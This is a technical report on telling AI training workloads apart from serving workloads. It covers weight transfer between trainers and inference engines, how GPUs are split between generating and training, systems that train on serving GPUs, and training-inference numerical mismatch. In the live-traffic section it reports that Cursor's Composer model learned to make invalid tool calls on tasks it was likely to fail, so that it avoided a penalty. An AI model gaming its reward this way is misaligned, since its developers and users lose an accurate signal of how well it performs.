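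These functions come with the ordinary vLLM package. vLLM's *Weight Transfer* page for the stable release lists them, so a copy of vLLM installed to serve customers can also contain the code for receiving weights from a trainer. To use the HTTP endpoints for weight transfer, an operator has to start the server with the developer-mode setting VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE=1, so a job record that includes this setting gives some indication of how the operator uses the server. However, a program that runs vLLM through its Python interface can call the same functions without HTTP.

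According to vLLM's developer documentation, a trainer can follow the published protocol without installing vLLM or using PyTorch. The rollout machines may therefore have an inference engine and no training library, while the training machines have a training library and no inference engine. A vLLM server can also report whether its operator configured weight transfer and which version of the weights it last received. This information is more useful for classifying the job than the package name.

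SGLang's ordinary server can also load new weights, either from disk, from memory it shares with a colocated trainer, or over the network from a separate trainer. The operator has to set an administrator key before SGLang will accept these commands. If the weights change partway through an answer, SGLang can report which version produced each token.

### Moving the weights of very large models

*When Shards Fly* (2026) examines a common arrangement in which both pools stop during an update until every engine has the complete new version. All the GPUs therefore wait for the slowest transfer.

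The wait depends mostly on the model's size and the connection. *What Broke & Why* measured 0.019 seconds, less than 0.2 percent of the step, to transfer 27 gigabytes over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs. For Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, the developers of Miles measured 53 seconds for a broadcast between two pools of 32 machines each.

A broadcast also sends far more data than the engine needs. If eight GPUs share a copy of the model, each receives all the weights and discards seven eighths of them. *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM*, by Hao, Hegde and colleagues, describes the sharded transfer that the vLLM project added in August 2026. Each inference worker fetches only its own part of the weights, from whichever training GPUs hold it.

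To do this, the trainer must determine in advance which part each worker will keep. That is hard because vLLM rearranges the weights as it loads them, in ways that depend on the model. For example, it may join three matrices into one and then cut the result into pieces. The developers solved this with a dry run at startup, in which vLLM applies its normal loading code to placeholders that have the shape of the weights but no data, and records every operation. During an update, the trainer repeats the recorded operations on the real weights, and each worker fetches the result.

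Hao and colleagues timed successive versions on Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion parameters, using two eight-GPU machines for training and two for generation:

| Method | Time per update |
|---|---|
| Broadcast | 64.72 s |
| Sharded transfer, first version | 25.02 s |
| With less gathering of weights among the training GPUs | 5.61 s |
| With gathering, sending and loading overlapped | 3.49 s |

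For Kimi K2, with 32 machines training and 16 generating, a weight update took 7.53 seconds. The model's weights take about 2 terabytes, and the 128 inference GPUs held four copies, so each GPU needed about 62 gigabytes. A broadcast would have sent the full 2 terabytes to each GPU.

Miles has a comparable method: the training GPUs write new weights directly into the memory of the inference GPUs. This cut the update time for Kimi K2 from 53 seconds to 7. But when the training and inference pools were one machine each, the method was up to 70 percent slower than a broadcast, because preparing the pieces of the weights took longer than sending all the weights.

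A trainer can also send only what has changed. One step of reinforcement learning alters a small part of the stored weight data, so the differences compress well. Cursor, which makes coding software, used this method for Composer 2, a model with about a trillion parameters. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), each update was a few gigabytes. The trainer uploaded each update to Amazon's S3 storage service, and inference clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded it and rebuilt the weights without needing a direct connection to the training cluster.

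Cursor trained the model, but a different company, Fireworks AI, ran the inference for the rollouts. Fireworks now advertises this as a product. The customer keeps its own trainer and requests rollouts through an interface compatible with OpenAI's, as an ordinary application would. A second interface accepts weight updates, which Fireworks says typically contain about 2 percent of the model and take less than a minute.

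### How many GPUs only generate

The developers of PRIME-RL tested vLLM's interface on GLM-5.1, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hao and colleagues report that 16 eight-GPU machines ran an 8-bit copy of the model in vLLM while another 16 trained the 16-bit version, so half of the 256 GPUs computed no gradients. The run was stable for more than 100 steps.

Other developers have used the same even split. RadixArk trained GLM-5.2 on 64 GPUs with Miles, and the Qwen-CUA run used 512 GPUs for about five days. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, used a larger share of its GPUs for generation when training its reasoning models, according to *Olmo 3* (2025).

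| Run | GPUs generating | GPUs training | Share generating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 test | 128 | 128 | 50% |
| GLM-5.2 with Miles | 32 | 32 | 50% |
| Qwen-CUA | 256 | 256 | 50% |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 160 | 64 | 71% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 56 | 16 | 78% |

Smaller projects divide their machines in a similar way. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small group of training machines and a larger group running vLLM, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes separate pools.

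Even with these shares, Ai2's trainer spent about 75 percent of its time waiting for rollouts. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) estimates that GPUs generating rollouts drew about 600 watts each, while those in the trainer drew 130 to 220. For the larger reasoning model, generation used 87 percent of the post-training energy, excluding stages shared with other models. The paper calls the generator "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment".

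The two pools may use different chips. Because memory bandwidth limits generation, a chip with modest computing power can do it well. *RollArt* (2025) describes training on NVIDIA's H800 and generating on its H20, which has less computing power but plenty of memory bandwidth. In tests for *AReaL-Hex* (2025), H800s were inefficient at generation, while five H20s trained more slowly than one H800, although their combined rated computing power is the same. A rollout pool of H20s would resemble a serving cluster in both hardware and software.

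### One step, counted in operations and in GPU time

A single step is enough to work out how far operations and GPU time can disagree. Take one with 512 rollouts of 8,192 tokens each, from a dense model with 32 billion parameters. The rollouts contain about 4.19 million tokens. At 2N operations per token for generation and 6N for training, the step needs:

- generation: 2 × 32 billion × 4.19 million ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁷ operations
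- training: 6 × 32 billion × 4.19 million ≈ 8.1 × 10¹⁷ operations

Generation is a quarter of the total.

For GPU time, the calculation needs the speed of each kind of work. Hugging Face's survey gives about 1,200 tokens per second for a model of this size on one H100. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and training is assumed here to reach 40 percent of that. In practice many GPUs would share the work, but the totals are:

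- generation: 4.19 million / 1,200 ≈ 3,500 seconds, or 58 GPU-minutes
- training: 8.1 × 10¹⁷ / (0.4 × 989 trillion) ≈ 2,030 seconds, or 34 GPU-minutes

Generation now takes 63 percent of the total. At 1,200 tokens per second, the GPU performs about 77 trillion operations per second, or 8 percent of its maximum.

The number and length of the rollouts cancel out of this comparison as long as the speeds stay the same. Generation takes more than half of the GPU time whenever training utilization is more than three times generation utilization, which here means training utilization above 23 percent.

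The example leaves out attention and the prompts, which add some work to both generation and training. It also leaves out the extra forward pass that many trainers run to recompute the log-probabilities of the rollouts before training on them. That pass takes 2N operations per token and would reduce generation to 20 percent of the operations and 56 percent of the GPU time.

The example's generation speed may also be lower than a well-tuned system would reach. The model's weights fill 64 of the GPU's 80 gigabytes and leave little room for the cache, so few rollouts can run together. If spreading each copy of the model over more GPUs doubled the speed per GPU, generation would take 46 percent of the time. The example also leaves out slow rollouts and tool calls that hold up the engine, which would raise generation's share.

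### The process, the job and the pipeline

A rule that sorts workloads into training and serving has to say what it is sorting. In the GLM-5.1 test, the answer changes with the unit:

- By process, half of the GPUs ran serving software and the other half ran training software.
- By job, the answer depends on how the operator started the run. A single job covering both pools would list both kinds of software. Two jobs would give one list that looks like serving and another that looks like training.
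- By pipeline, all 256 GPUs took part in training, because the whole run existed to change the model's weights.

Slurm and similar programs record work by job, but developers set a job's boundaries partly for convenience. Mellum2's developers divided a single cluster into training and inference machines when they launched the run. Cursor ran training and inference as separate services so that it could enlarge one without changing the other and keep training when the inference service failed. Both companies had good engineering reasons, and the computation serves the same purpose under either arrangement.

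The choice of unit can also change how much computing a rule covers. A rule that counted only processes that compute gradients would cover 128 of the 256 GPUs in the GLM-5.1 test and 64 of the 224 in the larger Olmo 3 run. In the worked example, it would cover three quarters of the operations but only 37 percent of the GPU time. Whether the law counts rollouts toward a model's training compute is a separate question.

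Judging the whole pipeline gives the same answer however the developer arranges the machines, but it requires knowing which jobs belong together, and one company's records may not show that. Cursor could describe the entire Composer 2 pipeline, while Fireworks had the rollout servers and received weight updates through a storage service. A complete list of the software on Fireworks' machines could have omitted any mention of a trainer. Training and serving are harder to separate when rollouts run on GPUs that also handle customer requests.

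### What still differs from serving customers

Gholipour and colleagues stress that generating rollouts is not ordinary serving, even though both use the same engines. A server that answers customers has to respond quickly to requests that arrive at unpredictable times. A trainer can send a large batch of prompts at once, and it matters less how long any one answer takes than when enough of them are ready for the next update. Several other differences are easier to observe from outside:

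- Weight updates: a rollout server receives new weights again and again. In the GLM-5.2 run with Miles, the median step took 263 seconds, and by default Miles updates the engines after every step. A customer service normally keeps the same weights until the company releases a new version.
- Grouped samples: the trainer asks for several answers to each prompt. The GLM-5.2 run used eight attempts at each task.
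- Log-probabilities: the engine returns one for every token it generates. For Composer 2, a mixture-of-experts model, it also returned which sub-networks had processed each token, so that the trainer could use the same ones.
- Destination: the answers go to a scorer and then to a trainer.

These signs appear in launch settings, request logs, network traffic or the server's record of its weight version, not in a list of installed packages. Some are weak by themselves, because an ordinary application may also request several answers and select the best, and inference engines can return log-probabilities to any client. Frequent weight updates are much more distinctive.

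But a model can also generate training data without receiving updates, and no trainer needs to be running at the time. For Olmo 3, Ai2 used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer, mostly to produce synthetic text for later training. An observer would have to know what Ai2 planned to do with the output to tell this work from a customer's large batch of requests.

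## Systems that serve users and train on the same GPUs

Companies that serve users buy enough GPUs for their busiest moments, and much of that capacity sits idle the rest of the time. Researchers have built systems that use this idle capacity for training. Other companies sell training as an online service, or train a model on what its users do. The table sorts these systems into four arrangements.

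| Arrangement | Weights that change | Software on the GPUs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts on serving GPUs | A separate model in training, not the one users talk to | Inference engine | Research prototypes |
| Fine-tuning inside a serving engine | A LoRA adapter | Inference engine with a backward pass added | Research prototypes |
| Training as a service | Each customer's LoRA adapter | Separate samplers and trainers, or one engine for both | In commercial use |
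| Learning from live traffic | The model that answers users | Inference engine, with a trainer that may run elsewhere | In commercial use |

### Rollouts on serving GPUs

Generating rollouts requires only an inference engine, so a GPU that serves customers already has the software for it. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs rollouts on such GPUs while they keep serving customers. The researchers work at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the Chinese company Alibaba.

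To estimate the spare capacity, the researchers replayed a day of recorded production traffic on eight H800 GPUs running an 8-billion-parameter model. Compute use averaged 18.9 percent and memory use 14.3 percent. These figures depend on how many GPUs they assigned to the traffic, but some slack is hard to avoid because demand can jump within seconds. In one five-minute stretch of a Microsoft trace, the busiest second had 4.2 times the average number of requests. Loading a model and starting its engine can take tens of seconds, so an operator who completely reassigned idle GPUs could not get them back in time.

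ROSE therefore keeps two models in the memory of each borrowed GPU, the customers' model and the one in training. Only one of them computes at a time, and customers come first. Before it lets rollouts run, the scheduler works out how long each customer's answer can wait:

slack = (time of the last token + time allowed per token) − current time − predicted time for the next token

If the limit is 150 milliseconds per token, the last token appeared 60 milliseconds ago, and the next will take 40 milliseconds to compute, the slack is 50 milliseconds. The scheduler uses the smallest slack among all active answers, and it uses a similar calculation to limit the wait for an answer's first token. ROSE also cuts long rollout prompts into pieces of, for example, 512 tokens, so that no single piece occupies the GPU for long.

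The two models share a pool of small memory pages for their key-value caches, and ROSE reserves part of the GPU's memory, such as 20 percent, for customers. When a burst of traffic starts to use up the reserve, ROSE halves the memory available to rollouts, cancels the ones that no longer fit, and sends them to other GPUs. This does little harm to training, since a rollout can wait a few seconds.

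On the serving GPUs, only the rollout model's weights change. The new values may have to come from another data center, over a much slower link than those inside a cluster. Like Cursor with Composer 2, ROSE sends only the changes, since more than 95 percent of the stored values stay the same from one training step to the next. It sends each changed value with its position. The positions take up space too, so the method stops helping once about 20 percent of the values change.

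Gao and colleagues say in their introduction that an update takes less than 20 seconds even at 20 gigabits per second. Their detailed measurements support this for the 8-billion-parameter model, whose updates took 7 seconds at 200 gigabits per second and no more than 10 at 5 gigabits. Updates to the 32-billion-parameter model took 21 seconds even at 200 gigabits and up to 30 at 5 gigabits. Most of the transfer overlaps with other work, so it lengthened training by at most 5 percent.

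The researchers tested ROSE on two H800 clusters. The smaller model had 16 dedicated GPUs and could borrow 16 serving GPUs, and the larger had 48 and could borrow 64. The models learned to play a grid game and carry out household tasks described in text, while the serving GPUs answered requests replayed from the Microsoft trace. ROSE's training throughput was 1.3 to 3.3 times that of systems that used only the dedicated GPUs.

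The largest gain came with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups of rollouts with identical rewards and generates more until it has enough useful ones. A single step can therefore need 5.7 times the usual number of rollouts, and borrowed GPUs help most at such peaks. The larger model could use up to 112 GPUs with ROSE and only 48 without it, so the comparison shows what a company can gain from GPUs it already owns. It doesn't show that ROSE is faster on equal hardware. Compared with two systems that also used extra GPUs, ROSE shortened rollout time by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5.

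Serving slowed down but stayed within the latency limits the researchers had set. For the larger model, the 99th-percentile time per token was 398 milliseconds, compared with 313 for another serving system that ran no rollouts.

ROSE uses vLLM to run both models on the serving GPUs, and starts the rollout model with vLLM's ordinary serving command. Megatron-LM runs only on the training GPUs, so a software list for the serving cluster would include no training library, as with other separate rollout pools. Even a list of the models on each GPU could wrongly suggest that a training run is active, because ROSE leaves common rollout models installed when no run is using them.

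### Borrowing whole GPUs

RLBoost, an earlier system (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), runs rollouts on GPUs whose owner can take them back at any moment. It is designed for spare GPUs in production clusters and for spot instances, which cloud companies rent out at discounts of up to 90 percent. Training stays on reserved GPUs because it needs constant communication between them, and each interruption would force a restart from saved weights.

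Rollouts don't depend on one another, so interruptions disrupt them less. RLBoost collects each token as the engine produces it. If a GPU becomes unavailable, another one processes the text so far and continues the answer. Compared with using only reserved GPUs, RLBoost raised training throughput by a factor of 1.51 to 1.97 and tokens trained per dollar by 28 to 49 percent in tests on rented H100s with models of 8 to 32 billion parameters.

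*ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues at Ant Group, 2026) also lends out whole GPUs, but it keeps the owner's model ready to return. The paper argues that keeping two large models on the same GPUs takes too much memory. A 373-gigabyte model spread over eight GPUs would take up about 47 of the 141 gigabytes on each, memory that the customers' model could otherwise use for its cache.

When a customer's model has received no requests for a set time, ModelLess puts its engine to sleep, keeps the weights in CPU memory, and gives the whole group of GPUs to another engine. For GLM-5.2, the engine releases its GPUs in about 1 second and wakes in about 4 seconds, while starting from scratch takes more than 4 minutes. This removes much of the delay that led Gao and colleagues to reject handing GPUs back and forth.

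Shi and colleagues examined a week of records from 1,100 H20 GPUs that served rarely used models. With a fixed waiting time of 60 seconds, about 38 percent of the GPU time could go to other work. They call this an idealized upper bound because it assumes, among other things, that there is always enough other work. Half the idle periods lasted about a minute or less, but most of the idle time fell in periods longer than an hour.

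Ant Group's ModelLess platform sells rollout generation as a product alongside online and batch inference. Rollouts rank below online requests and above batch work, and the customer's trainer pushes its weights into the engines assigned to it. One SGLang process can serve online users, then generate rollouts, and later run a batch job without restarting. The software is the same for all three uses, but the platform's own records differ because each request belongs to a product tier, and only the tier for rollouts and similar jobs accepts weights sent live from a trainer. Shi and colleagues have not yet tested that tier from end to end.

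Spare serving capacity can also be put to uses unrelated to training. *ConServe* (Qiao, Anzai and colleagues, 2024) fills it with batch requests for jobs such as summarizing documents, which don't change any weights.

### Fine-tuning inside a serving engine

In the systems above, the backward pass runs on other GPUs. FlexLLM and DeltaServe can run it on the GPUs that serve users because they train only LoRA adapters.

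An adapter changes the effect of a weight matrix W without changing W itself. If W has d rows and k columns, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices:

W_effective = W + BA

B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 16, the adapter has 131,072 weights and W has 16.8 million, so training needs gradients and optimizer state for less than 1 percent as many weights. Training also needs less arithmetic because the backward pass skips the gradients of the frozen weights, though it still has to carry the error back through every layer. The backward pass takes about 2N operations per token instead of 4N, for a total of about 4N with the forward pass.

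Serving engines already support adapters, because many companies offer several specialized versions of one model. The engine runs all users' tokens through W together and adds each user's BA separately.

*FlexLLM* (Miao, Oliaro and colleagues, 2024) combines serving and fine-tuning because fine-tuning can use the computing power that generation leaves idle. However, in its example with a 70-billion-parameter model, a generation step took 50 milliseconds and a fine-tuning step took 1,500, so running them as one step would make every user wait 1.5 seconds for the next token.

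FlexLLM avoids this by splitting the training text into small groups of tokens. In each step, it processes new prompts, generates one token for every active answer, and runs the forward and backward passes for as many training tokens as the latency target allows. Under heavy user traffic, it kept more than 80 percent of its peak fine-tuning speed. The paper contrasts this with systems that cannot fine-tune at all under such a load, but that limit follows from the assumption that they must give every GPU to serving.

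FlexLLM is a complete serving system, so a company would have to replace its existing engine to use it. DeltaServe adds fine-tuning to an engine that is already there. Chen, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) built versions for vLLM, SGLang and S-LoRA, a research engine for serving many adapters. It works as follows:

1. Before the engine runs its next batch of user requests, DeltaServe predicts how long the batch will take. If the latency limits leave room, it adds some training samples.
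2. The engine runs a single forward pass over the users' tokens and the training samples. It treats each sample as a request that uses a reserved adapter and needs no reply.
3. During this pass, DeltaServe saves the input to every layer for each training token.
4. Once it has 256 training tokens, a separate process on the same GPU runs the backward pass. It recomputes the intermediate results that DeltaServe did not save, computes the adapter's gradients, and updates the adapter.
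5. After each layer, the backward process checks whether users have sent new prompts, and pauses while the engine handles them. It can continue while the engine generates tokens.

The saved inputs take little memory. In a model with 32 layers, each taking 4,096 two-byte numbers as input, they take 262,144 bytes per token, or about 67 megabytes for 256 tokens.

Chen and colleagues tested DeltaServe with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on four A100 GPUs. They compared it with a conventional split in which three GPUs served users with vLLM and the fourth ran torchtune, a fine-tuning library. They used three traffic patterns, two of them synthetic and one a 20-minute trace from a coding assistant at the software company Nutanix.

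| Traffic | Training tokens per second with DeltaServe | Training speed compared with the split | Average user latency compared with the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short bursts | 1,797 | +77% | +22% |
| Long bursts | 1,233 | +21% | −20% |
| Nutanix trace | 1,418 | +39% | +45% |

DeltaServe answered every request within the limits of 400 milliseconds for the first token and 120 for each later one. With long bursts, answers were faster than under the split, because DeltaServe could use all four GPUs for serving when traffic peaked. On the production trace, though, the average request took 45 percent longer. That is acceptable only if the operator sees no value in answers faster than the limits.

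The gain in training speed may also reflect a poorly tuned comparison system. The table implies that torchtune trained on about 1,020 tokens per second. At 4N operations per token, that is 33 trillion operations per second, about a tenth of what an A100 can do. A better-tuned trainer on the fourth GPU might have matched or beaten DeltaServe.

Operators can choose a setting that slows user requests less. In a test on one consumer GPU, DeltaServe trained only in steps that had no user requests. Average latency rose by 2 percent, and training ran at 507 tokens per second. Mixing training samples into user batches raised training speed to 934 tokens per second but increased latency more.

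DeltaServe updates only the adapter, so users' answers stay the same until the operator starts serving with the updated version. The software is vLLM, an ordinary inference engine, with changes to about a dozen files and an added module of roughly 4,000 lines. A package list could therefore show vLLM and one unfamiliar name, but not Megatron-LM or DeepSpeed. Classifying work by process would not separate training from serving either, because the vLLM process runs the forward pass of training in the same batch as users' requests.

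### Tinker and training as a service

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, sells fine-tuning through an online service called Tinker, which had become generally available by December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). According to the company's product page (Thinking Machines, *Tinker*), the investment firm Bridgewater has used Tinker to train a 235-billion-parameter model to pick out relevant financial news, and Axiom Math uses it to train a system that proves theorems.

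Tinker breaks training into a few operations that a customer's program can request over the internet:

- **sample** generates text from the model.
- **forward_backward** runs the forward and backward passes over data that the customer sends, and adds up the gradients.
- **optim_step** uses the gradients to update the weights.
- **save_state** stores the weights and optimizer state, so that training can resume later.

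For reinforcement learning, the customer's program requests several answers with *sample*, scores them on the customer's computer, and sends them back with their rewards through *forward_backward*. It then calls *optim_step*, has Tinker load the new weights for sampling, and starts again. The service handles the GPUs. According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker* documentation, the program can run on a machine with no GPU, the models range from 1 billion to more than a trillion parameters, and customers can download the trained weights and serve them elsewhere.

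Tinker trains only LoRA adapters, which lets many customers share one copy of a base model. Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood* explains that a pool of machines repeats a cycle of a forward and backward pass and an optimizer step, and that each cycle can cover several customers' adapters at once. The company describes the pool as a single large training run that customers share. A job record for these machines might thus show one long job, although it contains many separate training runs that start and stop at different times.

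Thinking Machines describes separate pools of samplers and trainers in Tinker, so generation and training do not necessarily share GPUs. This resembles the separate pools of an ordinary reinforcement-learning run, except that several customers share both pools and the program in control runs somewhere else.

The host can recognize training from the requests themselves, because customers call *optim_step* only to change weights. Sampling requests are harder to classify because, according to Thinking Machines, customers can use the same *sample* call for chat, evaluation and rollouts. The host would have to check whether the customer later sends the answers back for training, and this check would miss customers who download the answers and train on them elsewhere.

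The customer's computer reveals much less. The client package is a 248-kilobyte file that runs on any platform, according to PyPI's *Tinker Python SDK*. A customer who installs the company's example programs also gets PyTorch and Transformers, which DepScope's *tinker-cookbook* lists among their dependencies. retrain, a training tool that can use Tinker, locally loads the dataset and the tokenizer, which turns text into tokens. So a laptop directing the training of a very large model may or may not have PyTorch installed, and either way the heavy computation happens on someone else's machines.

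Fireworks, the company that ran rollouts for Cursor, offers a similar service. According to Fireworks AI's *Core concepts*, the customer's loss function runs in a Python program on the customer's machine, while the model runs on remote GPUs. The host's own software may therefore never contain the formula that defines the training objective.

### One engine for both kinds of work

Thinking Machines does not publish the software behind Tinker, but others have written their own versions. Within days of Tinker's announcement, Moritz and Griggs (2025) released SkyRL tx, an open-source program that accepts the same requests as Tinker. They describe it as "an inference engine that also supports backward passes".

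A server puts incoming requests in a database that serves as a queue. The engine takes these requests and batches them across users. A worker, which holds the model and the optimizer state, then runs the forward and backward passes. Each engine has one base model with many adapters. Moritz and Griggs expected this design to save operators from maintaining two sets of software and copying weights between them. It could also remove small numerical differences between training and generation.

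SkyRL tx's developers also saw it as a way for a deployed model to keep learning. The engine that answers users could produce the training data, and the same program could then request an update. The developers presented this as a possibility and called SkyRL tx experimental.

Griggs, Moritz and Tang (2026) announced in February that SkyRL, a reinforcement-learning library, could run unmodified Tinker programs on a user's own GPUs. They hope Tinker's interface will become a standard for training, as OpenAI's did for inference. According to PyPI's *SkyRL* page, the developers have merged SkyRL tx into SkyRL. The page still describes SkyRL tx as a unified engine for training and inference. Other servers also accept requests from Tinker's client. They include TuFT, which lets several users fine-tune models on shared machines (PyPI, *TuFT*), and the one documented on Twinkle's *Tinker Client*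 page.

With a unified engine, the program's name no longer identifies which of the two workload types is running. The same installation of SkyRL could spend one day only generating text and the next training a hundred adapters, and the difference would be immediately visible in its request log.

### Learning from live traffic

In the arrangements so far, the answers that users receive and the rollouts used for training are different text. Cursor uses the same text for both with some of its users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains its coding model on what people do with the model's answers. The post is undated, but Daily Dose of Data Science places it in March 2026.

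Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from user sessions with the current version of the model. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, computes an update to all the model's weights, and tests whether the updated model has become worse. If it passes, Cursor deploys it. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Cursor keeps the cycle short so that nearly all the training data comes from the version it is about to update. Developers limit staleness in ordinary rollouts for the same reason.

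In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are modest, but they come from real use rather than simulated tasks.

Real users also exposed mistakes in the reward. At first, Cursor discarded sessions in which the model had made an invalid tool call. The model then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. Cursor now counts such calls as failures.

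An answer Composer writes in this system both serves the user and is a rollout. The GPU that generates it does the same work whether or not Cursor later trains on it. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether training runs on the GPUs that serve users. Even if Cursor trains and serves on separate GPUs, a rule based on the whole pipeline would have to count some of the work of serving users as training.

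Some of the signs that distinguish a rollout server are also weaker in these systems. A user normally sees one answer, so there may be no group of answers to the same prompt. The serving engines receive new weights every few hours instead of every few minutes. That is frequent for a user-facing service but slow for a rollout server, and a company that releases many versions could show the same pattern. The clearest evidence is in the path from user sessions to the trainer, which lies outside the serving software.

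Other companies may adopt this approach. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks answered "absolutely" when asked whether other application companies should follow Cursor's example. Fireworks sells the infrastructure for this, so his answer may reflect its commercial interest as much as his technical judgment.

### Training a draft model while serving

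A service can also learn from its traffic without changing the model users talk to. Many inference engines support speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks all the guesses in one forward pass. The engine keeps the guesses before the first one the main model rejects, and the main model supplies the next token. With the standard rule for accepting guesses, the draft model affects how fast answers are generated but not how probable each answer is.

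The speed depends on how often the guesses are right. If the main model accepts each guess with probability a, independently of the others, and the draft model makes k guesses at a time, one pass of the main model produces on average

(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a) tokens.

With four guesses, each check yields an average of about 2.3 tokens at an acceptance rate of 60 percent and 3.4 at 80 percent. A draft model trained on general text may guess badly when users mostly ask about a narrow subject, such as one company's code. Every check also produces the main model's own token predictions, so ordinary serving generates the data needed to improve the draft model.

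An operator who keeps training the draft model on this data runs backward passes and loads new weights into a live inference engine. The main model stays fixed, and the training is meant to make serving cheaper. Unless a record of weight updates shows which model changed, this service could look like a rollout server.

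## Why training and inference code are being made identical

In reinforcement learning, an inference engine generates a rollout, and a training library then calculates how likely the model was to generate it. Both programs use the same weights and text, so they should give each token the same probability, but the two values differ slightly. This difference, which researchers call the training-inference mismatch, can ruin a training run.

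Some developers correct for the mismatch in the training formula and leave the two programs unchanged. Others rewrite the programs to do exactly the same arithmetic, which can mean loading an inference engine's code into a trainer.

### Where the difference comes from

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training and serving, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, because each sum is rounded back down, but adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. GPUs usually keep running totals in 32 bits, which makes the errors much smaller, but a model adds up thousands of products in every layer, and errors in one layer carry into the next.

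*Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways engines and trainers calculate differently. Engines and trainers add numbers in different orders when computing attention. Engines often store the key-value cache in 8 bits, while trainers keep higher precision. The two also group operations into kernels (the small programs that run on a GPU) differently, so they round at different points.

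Results can also vary within one engine. A kernel may divide its work differently for large and small batches, so a token's probability can depend on how many other requests share the GPU. The number of GPUs can also change the result, because tensor parallelism splits some sums across GPUs and then combines the partial results.

Mixture-of-experts models make the problem worse. These models use scores to choose which sub-networks, or experts, process each token. A tiny difference in those scores can send the token to different experts in the two programs, which then use different weights. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that the differences between the programs stayed close to zero in a dense model. The mixture-of-experts model also had a few very large differences, which grew as the programs chose different experts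 in more layers.

### How the gap grows over a rollout

The usual measure of the gap for token t is

δ_t = log p_train − log p_rollout

where p_train is the trainer's probability for the token, p_rollout is the engine's, and the logarithm is natural. If the engine gives a token 0.50 and the trainer gives it 0.45, the gap is about −0.105.

Most gaps are far smaller. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the two programs on the words "The problem states that there exist real numbers", which an 8-billion-parameter model wrote while solving a math problem. The programs agreed closely on most of the words, but at "that" the trainer's most likely token was a colon followed by a line break, with a probability of 56 percent. In training runs with a smaller model, the average gap was small, but at the largest gap in a batch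 the two probabilities could differ by a factor of nearly 2.7.

The probability of a whole rollout is the product of its token probabilities, so the gaps add up:

log (P_train / P_rollout) = δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_T

A steady gap of 0.001 in each token's log-probability, or about 0.1 percent in its probability, adds up to 2 over 2,000 tokens, so the probability of the whole rollout is off by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4.

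The gaps only partly cancel, because the engine also samples the tokens. When rounding raises a token's probability in the engine, the engine samples that token more often, so the text contains too many tokens whose probability rounding has raised. If the gaps were equally often positive and negative, they would mostly cancel, and the typical total would be 0.001 × √2000 ≈ 0.045, an error of about 5 percent. Li, Xu and colleagues show that rare tokens are the most susceptible to these gaps. If rounding shifts the model's raw scores by at most ε, the gap for a token with probability p is at most about 2ε(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is near 1.

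Lower precision in the engine makes the total much larger. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) measured a gap of about 0.02 per token with an engine that used 8-bit weights. Over a long answer, the gap added up to 8.9, a factor of more than 7,000.

### When the gap destabilizes training

Methods such as GRPO are meant to be on-policy, which means that the model learns from its own current output. In its simplest form, the update is an average over rollouts of

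reward × gradient of log p_train

The average is correct only if the rollouts appear as often as the trainer's probabilities imply. If the engine is 7.4 times as likely as the trainer to generate a certain rollout, that rollout appears 7.4 times as often as it should and has too much influence on the update. The trainer is then learning from the output of a slightly different model. Old weights in the engine have a similar effect, but this mismatch remains even when the engine has the newest weights.

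Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew attention to the problem in August 2025, when they showed that vLLM and FSDP could give the same token opposite probabilities, 1 from one and 0 from the other. It was still unclear how much harm the mismatch alone did, because stale rollouts, bad settings and faulty rewards also make runs fail. To find out, the zero-mismatch study built VeXact, a rollout engine whose probabilities match FSDP's to the last bit, and compared it with vLLM in otherwise identical runs.

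With a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the vLLM run improved at first but began to decline after step 280. Its score on competition math problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067, while the VeXact run kept improving and reached 0.534. In GRPO runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter dense model, the training reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact but fell with vLLM, to about 0.4 in one version of the calculation and nearly to zero in another. In the second version, a standard measure of how far the model had moved looked normal for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling.

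The decline can come much sooner. *IsoExec* (Jiang, August 2026), a post about the SkyRL library, cites a run of GLM-5.2 at Fireworks in which the reward collapsed around step 20. The trainer's usual limit on large changes had discarded about 45 percent of the tokens. A run with matching arithmetic discarded none and stayed stable. In Jiang's own test, however, removing the mismatch made no meaningful difference to the reward over 50 steps. The mismatch in the VeXact comparison would also have looked harmless at 50 steps, so a short test can't show that a long run is safe.

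Precision also matters, even on easy tasks. In a test described in *Defeating the trainer generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026), a small model only had to learn to stop writing immediately, but it failed with the default 32-bit setting.

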